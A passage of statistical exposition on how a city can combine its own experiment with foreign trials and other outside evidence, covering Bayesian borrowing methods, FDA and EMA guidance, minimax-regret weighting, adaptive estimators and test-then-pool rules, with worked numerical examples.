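For a given s, the conviction still satisfies 1/ν = 1/n + s², but the analysis now updates s using the data. Suppose a foreign trial of 100 people has an average of 1.0, the city has 25 people, and s is either 0.1 or 1 with equal prior probability. If the city average is 1.1, the smaller s gets a posterior probability of 80 percent, and the analysis borrows heavily from the foreign trial. If the city average is 1.8, the smaller s gets 3 percent.

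The *meta-analytic-predictive prior* is the hierarchical model's prediction for a new site, such as the one with mean 1.1 and ν = 12. The robust version adds a vague component:

prior for θ = w·Normal(1.1, 1/12) + (1 − w)·Normal(c, 1/ν₀)

where c is the centre of the vague component and ν₀ its low conviction. This has exactly the form of a source averaged with a diffuse one, with w as the starting weight, and the posterior-weight formula from model averaging applies unchanged. The hierarchical part allows for ordinary differences between sites. The vague part allows for the possibility that the city is not exchangeable with the others, or that three trials gave too low a value of τ. If the city's 25 people averaged 2.3, the predictive prior alone would give an estimate of 1.91. Adding a vague component with ν₀ = 1, the same centre and equal starting weight would raise it to 2.25.

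The commensurate prior with two values of s has the same form, since the larger value gives a more diffuse version of the prior based on the foreign trial. With a continuous prior on s, it averages over many versions of different widths. The ordinary power prior differs because its discount is fixed. The following estimates all use the single foreign trial, which had 100 people and an average of 1.0.

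| Treatment of the foreign trial | City's average is 1.1 | City's average is 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 1.10 | 1.80 |
| Power prior, a = 0.1 | 1.07 | 1.57 |
| Commensurate prior, s = 0.1 or 1 | 1.05 | 1.76 |
| Averaged with a diffuse copy, ν = 1 | 1.03 | 1.76 |
| Taken at face value | 1.02 | 1.16 |

The FDA calls the power prior *static* discounting and the others *dynamic*. It notes that dynamic methods protect better against conflict between past and present data but require the analyst to choose more settings. It also mentions *elastic priors*, in which the analyst chooses a function that determines how much to borrow from a measure of how well the past and present data agree. Almost any function is possible, so a particular choice is hard to defend.

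### Averaging over subsets of sources

None of these methods represents the belief that some of the sources match the city exactly and the rest do not. *Multisource exchangeability models* do. With K sources there are 2^K subsets S that could match. For each one, the analyst pools the city's data with the sources in S, gives every other source a separate mean, and then averages:

posterior for θ = sum over S of α(S) × (posterior from the city's data and the sources in S)

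The weight α(S) is proportional to the starting weight of subset S multiplied by the probability of all the data if S is the right subset. *CARB*, the method for outside control groups in clinical trials, follows the same idea. With a single source, the only two options are to borrow or not to borrow, and the model is identical to averaging that source with a diffuse one.

With several sources, the results differ from those of ordinary model averaging. Suppose two foreign trials each average 1.0 and the local study averages 1.5, with 100 people in each of the three studies, and the city's 25 people average 1.1. All eight subsets of the three studies start with equal weight, and each separate mean has a vague prior centred on 1.1 with variance 1.

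| Sources that match the city | Weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Both foreign trials | 0.75 | 1.01 |
| One foreign trial (two subsets) | 0.20 | 1.02 |
| None | 0.02 | 1.10 |
| Local study only | 0.02 | 1.42 |
| Any other combination | below 0.01 | 1.16 to 1.23 |

The combined estimate is 1.03. Three-quarters of its weight is on an analysis that counts all 200 foreign participants, whereas model averaging would count at most 100.

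Part of that confidence is unjustified. This version of the model has no subset in which the two foreign trials match each other but not the city, so their agreement alone multiplies the odds of borrowing from both, compared with borrowing from neither, by about seven, regardless of the results in the city. That inference is clearly wrong if both trials took place in the same foreign country. Adding the missing possibility would fix this but lengthen the list of subsets, which already has 1,024 entries for ten sources. The weights also depend on the width of the vague priors, as they do in model averaging.

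### What drug regulators accept

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2026 is open to all these methods without prescribing one. It describes a trial of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent *C. difficile* infection that the agency approved in 2022. The trial's main analysis borrowed from an earlier placebo-controlled trial of the same product. A company that wants to borrow must justify the relevance of each source and explain why it could not reasonably do without borrowing. So far such proposals have mostly concerned children and rare diseases.

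The guidance explains why a company would discount adult results in a trial on children. At full strength, the adult results would often satisfy the usual criteria for success before the first child enrolled, and the children's own results could hardly change the conclusion. A prior with the same centre but a wider spread allows the children's results to change it. The FDA asks companies to report the prior's effective sample size over the whole plausible range of results, and to simulate what happens when the past and present data conflict. It also sees an advantage in settling the borrowing method before anyone has seen the results to be borrowed. The city could easily adopt all of these practices.

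The starting weights in a mixture mean little without the width of the vague component, so the guidance is too simple where it says that these weights can be read as the probability that a source applies.

In June 2026 the FDA revised a separate draft on trials that cover several drugs or diseases. The agency describes a range of methods from separate analyses to complete pooling, with hierarchical models in between, and says that separate analyses may be most appropriate for many basket trials. Companies should test their method in cases where the drug works in only some of the diseases, the kind of case in which the four-site example went wrong.

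Statisticians have mostly welcomed the FDA's draft Bayesian guidance. In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek would treat all borrowing as hierarchical modelling, ideally including features of each trial that help explain why effects differ. They would also extend borrowing well beyond children and rare diseases, and they regard the agency's greater flexibility on false-positive rates when the prior is informative as a major break with the past. PhRMA, a trade group for drug companies, told the agency that some of its evaluation and documentation demands could discourage certain Bayesian approaches, according to RAPS's *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance*.

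European regulation is at an earlier stage. The European Medicines Agency's *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) acknowledges that the agency's position on Bayesian methods in confirmatory trials is unclear. Its open questions include how to measure the weight of prior information and how to control errors. It schedules a draft reflection paper for September 2027 and the final version for June 2028. In May 2026, the agency began separate work on external control groups with its *Concept Paper on the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026).

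### Matching the method to the belief

If the city believes that one of its sources is right and the others are not, it can use model averaging with a diffuse source. If it thinks they are all somewhat off, in unpredictable ways, it should use a hierarchical model. A commensurate prior suits this case when there is only one past trial, and a power prior is enough if the city already knows how much to discount. If the city believes that some sources match exactly but doesn't know which, it should use a multisource model. If it knows which places resemble it, it can build that knowledge into a smoothing prior.

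Past results provide some guidance before the new experiment starts. If the three foreign trials had the same true mean, averages as far apart as 0.9, 1.0 and 1.4 would occur less than once in a thousand times, so it is very unlikely that all three trials' true means match the city's. But three averages are too few to tell whether the sites vary smoothly or whether two are alike and the third is different.

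The city's sources are also of different kinds. Foreign trials of one programme suit a hierarchical model, but a local study with confounding is hardly exchangeable with them. The city can therefore pool the foreign trials first and average the result with its other evidence. Suppose it starts with equal weights on the pooled trials (ζ = 1.1, ν = 12), a local study already discounted for confounding (ζ = 1.5, ν = 50) and a diffuse source (ζ = 1.1, ν = 1). If the outcomes of 25 people in the city then average 1.3, the weights become 0.38, 0.46 and 0.15, and the estimate is 1.34. The local study and the pooled trials are equally far from this average, but the local study gets more weight because its prediction was narrower. The discount for confounding affects how narrow that prediction is, so it is the number that most needs scrutiny.

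## Choosing weights for the worst case

All the methods so far need probabilities, such as a starting weight for each source or a prior on how much places differ. A city official who feels unable to supply them may still be willing to say how wrong a source could be, for example that the effect abroad is within 0.1 of the effect at home. She can then choose the option whose worst possible result is least bad.

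If she judged rules only by their worst-case welfare, she would never adopt a new programme, because it might do great harm while keeping the present arrangement changes nothing. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove that ignoring all the data is optimal under this criterion. Regret avoids this problem because it includes the benefit lost by rejecting a good programme as well as the harm done by adopting a bad one. The *minimax-regret* rule is the one with the smallest maximum regret.

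### The weighted-sum rule

In *Evidence Aggregation for Treatment Choice*, Takuya Ishihara and Toru Kitagawa apply this criterion to published studies. Each study reports an estimate of the programme's effect and a standard error. The planner gives the studies weights that add up to one and adopts the programme if the weighted sum of the estimates is positive. All effects are net of the cost per person, so zero is the break-even point. Unlike the posterior weights in Bayesian model averaging, these weights do not depend on the estimates, so she can fix them before she sees any results.

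Let t be the true effect in the city, and suppose it is positive. The right decision is to adopt, so the regret is t multiplied by the probability that the rule rejects the programme. The weighted sum is normal with standard error s. Its mean is t plus the combined bias of the studies, which the official's bounds limit to b in either direction. In the worst case the combined bias is −b and the mean is t − b. The probability of a negative sum is then Φ((b − t)/s), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This gives

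maximum regret = the largest value, over all t ≥ 0, of t·Φ((b − t)/s)

A harmful programme gives the same maximum by symmetry. Regret is low when t is small, because mistakes then matter little, and when t is large, because mistakes are rare, so it peaks in between. With no bias, the peak is at a t of about 0.75s, where the rule makes a mistake 23 percent of the time and the regret is 0.17s. The planner repeats this calculation for different weights and chooses those with the lowest maximum regret.

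### A trial at home and a study abroad

Suppose the city's own trial is unbiased and has a standard error of 0.3 (about 22 people in each arm), and an outside study has a standard error of 0.1 (about 200 people in each arm). With equal weights and an outside bias of at most 0.1, b is 0.05, s is √(0.15² + 0.05²), or 0.158, and the maximum regret is about 0.040. The table shows other cases.

| Weight on the outside study | Maximum regret, bias at most 0.1 | Maximum regret, bias at most 0.3 |
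|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| 0.25 | 0.044 | 0.058 |
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.077 |
| 0.6 | 0.039 | 0.090 |
| 0.9 | 0.046 | 0.155 |
| 1 | 0.051 | 0.174 |

If the bias is at most 0.1, either study alone gives a maximum regret of 0.051, and the best weight on the outside study is about 0.6. Pooling the two studies as if there were no bias would give the outside study a weight of 0.9. If the bias could be as large as 0.3, even a small weight on the outside study increases the maximum regret, so the city should drop it.

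The outside study is worth including only if its bias bound is below about 0.23, which is three-quarters of the standard error of the city's trial. This cutoff does not depend on the outside study's precision. Raising the study's weight from zero to a small value w reduces the standard error by 0.3w and adds w times the bound to the worst-case bias. Each unit of standard error adds 0.17 to the maximum regret and each unit of bias adds about 0.23, so the two effects on regret cancel when the bound is about 0.23.

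A planner who wanted the smallest worst-case mean squared error would minimise b² + s² instead. A small bias adds very little to this sum once squared, so she would always give the outside study some weight. With a bound of 0.3, that weight would be 0.47 and her maximum regret would be 0.074, 44 percent above the minimum. Ishihara and Kitagawa find a similar excess, about 40 percent, in one of their simulations.

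In this example, setting the bound too low raises maximum regret more than setting it too high. If the city uses a weight of 0.6 because it believes the bias is at most 0.1, but the true bound is 0.3, its maximum regret is 0.090 instead of 0.051. If it drops the study when the true bound is 0.1, its maximum regret is 0.051 instead of 0.039.

### Fourteen job-training trials

Ishihara and Kitagawa use their rule to decide whether to offer job training to women aged 25 and over in Japan, the United Kingdom and Peru. Their evidence is 14 estimates of the training's effect on employment from randomised trials in eight other countries. They assume that the effects in two populations differ by at most a constant C times the distance between them in sex, age, OECD membership, economic growth and unemployment.

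To choose C, they left out one study at a time, made the decision from the others, and used the omitted estimate to judge it. The value with the best results was 0.025, which predicted the sign of the omitted estimate in 11 of the 14 cases. The weighted estimates, in percentage points of employment, were:

| Weights chosen for | Japan | United Kingdom | Peru |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | 5.9 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
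| Minimax mean squared error | 4.6 | 5.9 | 3.1 |
| Hierarchical Bayes | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

If training costs $1,500 per person and a new job pays $30,000 for one year, the programme breaks even when it raises employment by 5 percentage points. At that cost, the minimax-regret weights favour training in Japan and the United Kingdom, the squared-error weights only in the United Kingdom, and the Bayesian weights in neither. For Japan, the Bayesian rule's maximum regret is about three times that of the minimax-regret rule, but this comparison matters only to someone who judges rules by their worst case.

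The recommendation for Japan is fragile. It gives a weight of more than 0.6 to one American trial, whose estimate was 7.1 points with a standard error of 4.6. The chosen C implies that the true effect for Japanese women is within about 2 points of the true American effect, although the 14 estimates range from −2.5 to 24.5. The paper reports that the decision is the same for every C of at least 0.02, but a larger C mostly moves more weight to the nearest study, so this result does not test whether the American trial is the right one to rely on.

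The paper acknowledges that it has no theoretical justification for choosing C from the data. It also does not account for publication bias or for differences in the studies' credibility beyond their standard errors. A city could allow for confounding in a local study by widening that study's bound.

### When a lottery is best

Suppose the city has no trial of its own, and a very large foreign trial finds an effect of almost exactly zero. If the bias could be as large as 0.3, the effect in the city could be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.3. Adopting the programme for everyone, or for no one, risks a regret of 0.3. Giving it to a random half of the population limits the regret to 0.15.

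Randomising of this kind reduces maximum regret when the bias bound of the nearest study is more than about 1.25 times its standard error. Ishihara and Kitagawa show that a planner who instead treats everyone or no one increases her maximum regret by at most 5 percent when that ratio is 2, by at most 59 percent when it is 10, and by less than 100 percent at any ratio. A small increase can be worth accepting because a uniform policy is easier to administer and treats people alike. In their job-training application the ratio was always below 1.25, so a lottery would not have helped. A lottery would not help a city with its own unbiased trial either, because its ratio is zero.

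When even unlimited data would leave the effect very uncertain, infinitely many rules are minimax-regret. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that all of them sometimes randomise, and they identify the one that does so least often. That rule would suit an official who accepts the minimax-regret criterion but dislikes randomising.

### A set of priors

Officials whose beliefs are too vague for a single prior but more informative than a bound can use a set of priors, usually written Γ. A *Gamma-minimax* rule minimises the largest expected regret over the priors in Γ. It is the ordinary Bayes rule if Γ contains one prior, and the minimax-regret rule if Γ contains every prior that respects the bounds.

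In *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2024) compare two versions of the worst-case approach. In the *ex-ante* version, the planner chooses a complete rule before the data arrive, as if playing against an opponent who must choose a prior from Γ before seeing the trial's result. In the *ex-post* version, the opponent chooses after seeing the result. The two versions generally recommend different decisions, and randomising can be optimal in both.

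For example, suppose the city's only evidence is a foreign trial with a standard error of 0.3. The official has a very wide belief about the effect abroad, centred on zero, and is sure only that the city's effect is within k = 0.3 of the effect abroad. Let Γ contain every prior that fits this description. In the ex-ante version, she should adopt the programme if the estimate is positive, because k is one standard error and this rule is optimal for k up to 1.25 standard errors. For k above that limit, she should randomise when the estimate is close to zero.

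In the ex-post version, she should randomise whenever the estimate is within about 0.13 of zero, even though k is only one standard error. If the estimate is 0.05, for instance, she should give the programme to about 69 percent of people. The versions differ because, before the data arrive, the rule might lead to either decision, so the opponent cannot concentrate on one kind of mistake. After a positive estimate, the opponent knows she is inclined to adopt and can choose a prior under which adopting does the most harm.

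The ex-ante version suits a city that announces its decision rule before running a trial. An official reading someone else's published trial needs the ex-post version. Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide take a related, intermediate approach in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*. Applied here, their approach averages over the effect abroad, which the data can identify, and takes the worst case only over the gap between the two places, which the data cannot identify.

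### Adapting to an unknown bound

Armstrong, Kline and Sun (2023), in *Adapting to Misspecification*, propose an estimator for people who cannot agree on a bound. For each possible bound, they divide an estimator's worst-case mean squared error by that of an oracle, the estimator that would be best if that bound were known to be correct. They call this ratio the *adaptation regret* and look for the estimator whose highest ratio is as low as possible.

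The exact solution needs a computer, but a simple rule comes close. The city calculates two estimates, one from its own trial and one that pools the trial with the outside study at face value. If they differ by less than λ standard errors of the difference, it uses the pooled estimate. Otherwise it starts from its own estimate and moves λ standard errors towards the pooled one. The threshold is approximately

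λ = 0.45 − 0.24·ln(r)

where r is the variance of the pooled estimate divided by the variance of the city's own.

With standard errors of 0.3 and 0.1, the pooled variance is 0.009, so r is 0.1 and λ is about 1. The difference between the city's estimate and the pooled estimate has a standard error of 0.285. Suppose the city's trial gives 0.5. If the outside study gives 0.3, the pooled estimate is 0.32, which is close enough to 0.5 for the city to use. If the outside study gives 0.1, the pooled estimate is 0.14, and the city's estimate moves only to 0.21. The outside study can't move it below 0.21, even with a result of −1 or −10.

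Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the method with the effect of newspapers on voter turnout in American presidential elections. A trusted but imprecise estimate was that one more newspaper raised turnout by 0.43 percentage points (standard error 0.14). A more precise estimate that might be biased was 0.26 (standard error 0.09). The simple rule gave 0.36. Its mean squared error was never more than 46 percent above the oracle's, and no estimator could guarantee a limit below 44 percent.

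They also examined a common practice in applied work, which is to use the precise estimate unless a test finds a significant difference between the two estimates. This can give more than twice the oracle's mean squared error when the bias is moderate, because the test often misses a bias large enough to matter.

The penalty for adapting is larger when the outside study is much more precise than the trial. In the city's case, the rule reduces the mean squared error to 23 percent of the trial's own if the outside study is unbiased, but can raise it to 190 percent if the study is badly biased. Armstrong and colleagues suggest limiting the worst-case error in such cases. If the city will accept at most 150 percent, λ falls to about 0.75, and the error with an unbiased study rises to 33 percent. This limit seems better for a city that doubts the outside study.

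The method does not let the city report a narrower confidence interval, because any interval that is valid for every possible bias must be about as wide, on average, as the one from the city's own trial. It also minimises squared error rather than regret, so it does not directly give the best decision. Ishihara and Kitagawa mention the method as a possible way to handle the unknown C in their own approach, but have not worked it out.

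### Choosing what to learn from an experiment

Sometimes no affordable experiment can measure the whole effect that matters. For example, a small pilot of cash transfers cannot show how wages would change if every poor family received them. In *Learning What to Learn*, Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2025) ask which part of such an effect an experiment should measure when the rest must be estimated from outside evidence whose bias is unknown.

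They also compare the researcher's worst-case mean squared error with that of an oracle that knows the bias bound and, in this case, chooses the experiment as well as the estimator. For estimators that are linear in the evidence, the largest ratio of the researcher's error to the oracle's is the greater of the *variance regret* and the *bias regret*. The variance regret is the variance under the chosen plan divided by the smallest variance that any plan could achieve. The bias regret is the same ratio for the worst-case squared bias.

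Suppose the effect of a policy is the direct effect of a school-attendance condition plus twice an income effect. Outside studies estimate each effect with a variance of 0.01 and a bias of at most B. The city can afford one experiment, which could measure either the direct effect with a variance of 0.01 or the income effect with a variance of 0.03. For simplicity, the new estimate replaces the old one.

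| Experiment measures | Variance | Worst squared bias | Variance regret | Bias regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 0.05 | 4B² | 1 | 4 |
| Income effect | 0.13 | B² | 2.6 | 1 |

The city should measure the income effect, because the larger of its two ratios is then 2.6, compared with 4 if it measures the direct effect. It does not need to know B, which cancels out of the bias regret. A design chosen only for its variance would measure the direct effect and leave the city dependent on outside evidence for the income effect, which counts double.

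Epanomeritakis and Viviano apply the method to cash transfers and schooling in Kenya, using earlier evidence from Mexico's programme. The possible experiments were a conditional transfer, an unconditional transfer and an employment programme. They report that their design needed a significantly smaller sample than the usual variance-minimising allocation to achieve the same mean squared error.

The approach works best when every feasible plan must rely on some outside evidence. If the city can run an unbiased trial of the whole effect, the smallest possible bias is zero, and a linear estimator that gives the outside study any fixed weight has infinite bias regret. The adaptive estimator is more useful in that case because it limits how far the outside study can move the result.

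### Is the worst case worth guarding against?

The main objection to minimax regret is that its answer depends on a bound nobody knows and may protect against cases nobody believes in. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, notes that the cases that produce the maximum regret are often implausible. But the worst case in the city's example could easily happen. With equal weights and a bound of 0.1, it is a true effect of about 0.14 and an outside study that is too low by 0.1.

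The objection is stronger when the bound is wide. Suppose the official thinks every bias between −0.3 and 0.3 is equally likely. The outside study then has a typical error of 0.2, including its sampling error, compared with 0.3 for the city's own trial. Weighting by precision would give the outside study 69 percent of the weight, but minimax regret gives it none. Ten such studies would also get no weight, because in the worst case all ten are biased by 0.3 in the same direction, which is unlikely if they come from very different places.

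An official who can defend the belief that all these biases are equally likely should use it as a prior. But a prior on the bias, like a bound, depends on numbers that nobody knows, and a rough bound is often enough. In the example with two studies, the city only has to judge whether the bias could exceed 0.23 to decide whether to include the outside study. If both estimates have the same sign, even that is unnecessary, because all positive weights lead to the same decision.

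The results can also show that a bound on bias was wrong. If the city's trial gives 0.5 and the outside study gives −1, the estimates are nearly five standard errors apart, so a bias of at most 0.1 is no longer credible. The rule that gives the outside study a weight of 0.6 would still produce −0.4 and reject the programme. Opocher, like Finan and Pouzo, suggests guarding only against the possibilities that remain after the data arrive. This is sensible, but the maximum regret calculated beforehand no longer applies once the official changes the rule. Even if she keeps the rule, that figure is an average over all the samples she might have drawn, so it does not guarantee a good recommendation from her actual sample.

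Armstrong and colleagues also defend the adaptive estimate for groups whose members disagree. They imagine several committees, each adopting the bound that its most sceptical member wants. If the adaptive estimate performs nearly as well as one made knowing the bound, all the committees can accept it and stop arguing about whether the outside study applies. If the outside study is far more precise than the trial, the gap in performance is too large for this to work, and the committees still have to argue about the bound.

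## The cost of trusting a wrong source or dropping a right one

Kitagawa asked Finan and Pouzo how much a decision-maker gains or loses by using past evidence instead of ignoring it. A minimax rule addresses this only for the worst bias the city allows for. To see how much harm each error does, the city needs to know the gain or loss for small, medium and large biases separately.

### One source as large as the experiment

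Suppose the city has 100 people in an arm, so that the sample mean has a standard error of 0.1, and one source with ν = 100. The source's estimate is wrong by k of these standard errors, so at k = 3 its bias is 0.3.

If the city always pools the two, its estimate lies halfway between the sample mean and the source's estimate. The error is then half the sampling error plus half the bias. Dividing its mean squared error by that of the sample mean alone gives

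relative error = (1 + k²)/4

This is below 1 only if k is less than √3, or about 1.7, so the source helps in this example if it is off by less than 0.17.

The city can instead average the source with a diffuse one. In the table, the diffuse source has ν = 1, the same starting weight and a prior mean equal to the true mean. The figures are relative errors, averaged over all the samples the experiment might produce.

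| k | Bias | Always pool | Average with a diffuse source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 2.50 | 1.63 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 4.25 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 6.50 | 1.29 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 9.25 | 1.07 |

Ignoring the source gives a relative error of 1 in every row. Wrongly excluding a source therefore multiplies the error by at most four here, when the city drops a perfect source. If the city always pools, wrongly including a source can increase the error without limit. Averaging increases the error by at most about 66 percent over ignoring the source, at a bias of roughly 3.5 standard errors. But it doesn't make a moderately biased source useful, because it becomes worse than ignoring the source at almost the same bias as pooling does.

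The row for k = 0 understates the error of both methods, because a real trial has sampling error. Across trials of 100 people from an identical population, k has a standard deviation of 1. Averaged over such trials, the relative error is 0.50 with pooling and 0.60 with averaging. By averaging, the city gives up about a fifth of the possible gain because it does not know that the trial matches.

The city can use base rates on how much results differ between places to judge which rows it should worry about. Suppose its sources' biases centre on zero, with the standard deviation shown below. A city that knows this standard deviation can lower the source's conviction to match, for example to ν = 25 for a standard deviation of 0.2.

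| Standard deviation of the bias | Always pool | Average with a diffuse source | Discount to match the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 2.50 | 1.05 | 0.90 |

Discounting does best on average because it uses the spread, which plain averaging ignores. But discounting protects less against an unusually bad source. If a source with ν = 25 is off by 0.6, discounting gives a relative error of 2.1, compared with 1.07 for averaging at full conviction. This is a reason to discount first and then average.

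### Why moderate biases do most damage

When k is 6, the source's prediction is so far from the sample mean the city observes that the source usually gets less than 1 percent of the weight. When k is 1, the source usually keeps about 85 percent, but the precision it adds outweighs a bias of one standard error. Between these values, the bias is large enough to do harm but too small to detect reliably.

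Chance makes this worse, because the city gives the source the most weight when its own sample errs in the same direction. Suppose the source is 0.3 too high. If the sample mean happens to be 0.1 too high as well, the two are only 0.2 apart, so the source gets 72 percent of the weight and the estimate is 0.17 too high. If the sample mean is instead 0.1 too low, the source gets 12 percent of the weight and the estimate is 0.08 too low.

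*Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues, 2022) explains why no method can avoid such losses altogether. The city can estimate the source's bias only from the gap between the source and its own sample. That gap includes the sampling error of both, so the city can estimate the bias no more precisely than it can estimate the true mean from its sample alone. The paper also gives the example of a source that is just a made-up constant. Because the constant contains no information, no rule for combining it with the sample could reduce the error for every possible true mean.

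This argument applies to a single mean. The statistician Charles Stein showed that with three or more means, shrinking them jointly can always reduce the total squared error, but it does not always reduce the error of each mean. A city that cares about one particular arm therefore has no guarantee of a smaller error for that arm.

Oberst and colleagues recommend plotting the relative error against the bias, which the columns above show in numbers. In a simulation with two equally precise estimates, most of the methods they compared did worst when the bias was between three and five standard errors. They also simulated a blood-pressure trial with 9,361 patients and an observational study of 100,000 in which doctors gave intensive treatment more often to patients with kidney disease. Combining the two studies did better than using the trial alone when kidney disease multiplied the odds of intensive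 treatment by less than about 2.7. An analyst can more easily judge whether confounding is likely to be that strong than guess a bias in standard errors.

The city can sometimes detect a conflict between the source and the data from a posterior with two peaks. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* treats strong separation between the peaks as a sign that the analysis has not resolved this conflict. But with the convictions used here, two peaks can appear only if the sample mean and the source are at least about three standard errors apart. When k is 3, most of the damage happens in samples where the gap is smaller than that.

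### Testing before pooling

A common alternative is *test-then-pool*. The analyst tests whether the source and the new data differ, pools them if the test finds no significant difference, and otherwise uses the new data alone. The method is easy to explain, and many people do something similar informally when they check whether an old study "looks consistent" with a new one.

In the city's example, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of 0.141, so a city using a test at the 5 percent level pools them whenever they are less than 0.277 apart. Suppose the source's estimate is 1.30. If the sample mean is 1.02, the test rejects and the estimate is 1.02. If the sample mean is 1.03, the test does not reject and the estimate is 1.165, so a change of 0.01 in the sample mean changes the estimate by almost 0.15.

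The test also misses many harmful biases. It leads the city to pool 78 percent of the time when k is 2 and 41 percent when k is 3. The analyst then treats the source as if it were known to be right, whereas model averaging would leave some weight on the diffuse source.

*Evaluation of the Fill-it-up-design to use historical control data* reports that Viele and his co-authors recommended raising the significance level to 10 or 20 percent, so that the test rejects more sources. It adds that failing to find a difference does not show that two groups are comparable. With an *equivalence test*, the analyst instead pools only if the data show that the difference is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. This is safer, but a small experiment often cannot show equivalence even for a perfect source.

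Oberst and colleagues propose a smoother rule, which estimates the weight that would minimise the mean squared error. With independent estimates, the source's weight is

weight = σ² / (gap² + σ² + σ_s²)

where σ and σ_s are the standard errors of the sample mean and the source, and the gap is the difference between the two estimates. If both standard errors are 0.1, the source gets half the weight when the gap is zero and 18 percent when it is 0.19. The table compares this rule with two versions of test-then-pool, for the same source and experiment as before.

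| k | Test at 5% | Test at 20% | Smooth weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 1.66 | 1.44 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 2.13 | 1.30 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 1.06 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 6 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

The 5 percent test more than doubles the error at k = 3. The 20 percent test reduces the worst loss but gives up much of the benefit of a good source. Smooth weighting has the smallest worst loss, about 16 percent, and also the smallest gain. Oberst and colleagues prove that its mean squared error never exceeds 2.25 times that of the unbiased estimate, whatever the source's bias and precision, provided the variances are known and the two estimates are independent. The adaptive estimators that cap the loss relative to an oracle similarly give up some of the gain to limit the worst loss.

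Averaging with a diffuse source is more attractive than smooth weighting for a source that is probably good, but smooth weighting is safer for one of doubtful origin. A single small experiment doesn't provide enough data to choose between the two methods, so the city has to choose based on what it knows about the source.

None of these rules protects against bias introduced before the analysis, when someone chooses which sources to consider. Chiam, König and Posch (2026), in *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls*, give the example of three past control groups with response rates of 15, 20 and 25 percent. An analyst who expects a rate near 20 percent might drop the last group for a plausible reason, such as its age. This lowers the average from 20 to 17.5 percent, which makes a new treatment look better. The bias can arise even if all three groups come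 from the same population as the new trial. Test-then-pool and mixture priors both leave part of this bias in the estimate, so the city should choose its sources on grounds other than their results.

### The 2026 simulations

Finan and Pouzo tested their method in simulated experiments with two arms. Outcomes had a mean of 1.0 in the control arm and 1.3 in the treatment arm, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. Each arm had 25, 50, 125, 250 or 375 people, and the informative sources were half as large as the arm, equally large or twice as large. They ran 1,000 experiments for each combination and recorded the error in the control arm.

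They compared three sets of sources. The first paired a diffuse source with an unbiased one, the second paired the diffuse source with one that was too high by 1.0, and the third contained all three. The diffuse source always had ν = 1 and the correct mean. They report the absolute error multiplied by √N, which averages about 0.8 for the sample mean at every sample size. The results below are for 25 people per arm, with the figure for the sample mean in the same runs in brackets.

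| Size of source relative to the arm | Unbiased source | Biased source | Both sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.879 (0.818) | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.536 | 0.864 (0.830) | 0.570 |
| 2 | 0.425 | 0.804 (0.796) | 0.446 |

When an unbiased source was available, the method reduced the error by between a fifth and almost a half, depending on the source's size. Adding a biased source did little harm, because its average weight was at most 0.034 even with 25 people. With 50 or more people, the results were practically the same as with the unbiased source alone.

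The gain grew slowly with the size of the experiment. At 375 people per arm, the scaled errors with an unbiased source were 0.551, 0.442 and 0.332 for the three source sizes. Giving the unbiased source all the weight would have reduced them to about 0.53, 0.40 and 0.27. The method had not quite reached those limits because the diffuse source still had some weight.

When the only source was biased, the method did worse than the sample mean at 25 people for every source size. The gap was largest, about 7 percent, for the smallest source. By 50 people it had nearly closed.

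These results make the method look safer than it is because the simulated bias was large. A bias of one standard deviation is 5 standard errors with 25 people, 7 with 50 and 19 with 375. The simulations therefore start past the peak in the risk table, and larger experiments move further from it. When the source and the arm each have 25 people, the recalculated relative mean squared error is 1.11 at a bias of 1.0 and 1.40 at a bias of 0.6. With 375 people, a bias of about 0.2 would be much more troublesome than the simulated bias of 1.0.

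A bias of 0.2 is also more realistic, because few cities would consider a programme for transfer if they expected its mean outcome to be wrong by a full standard deviation.

### Fixed bias and the worst case

Finan and Pouzo's assurance that the procedure never does worse than the new experiment alone applies only to the rate at which the error shrinks. A method whose mean squared error is always 1.6 times that of the sample mean has the same rate, because both errors fall in proportion to 1/N. The theorem leaves out the constant factor, which the risk table measures. Finan and Pouzo qualify the assurance with "up to constants" at one point, and they acknowledge the small-sample losses when they discuss their simulations.

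The theorem also holds the bias fixed while the experiment grows. Since k equals the bias multiplied by √N, a fixed bias moves down the risk table as people join, and the loss it causes eventually disappears. A source that is off by 0.35 is at the worst point when N is 100, but at N = 400 its bias is 7 standard errors and the method gives the source almost no weight.

But no sample size eliminates the loss for every bias. With 400 people, a source that is off by 0.18 is in the same position as the other source was with 100. With 10,000 people, and again a source of equal size, the worst bias is about 0.04. A guarantee for each fixed bias therefore still allows a serious loss at some bias in every experiment the city might run.

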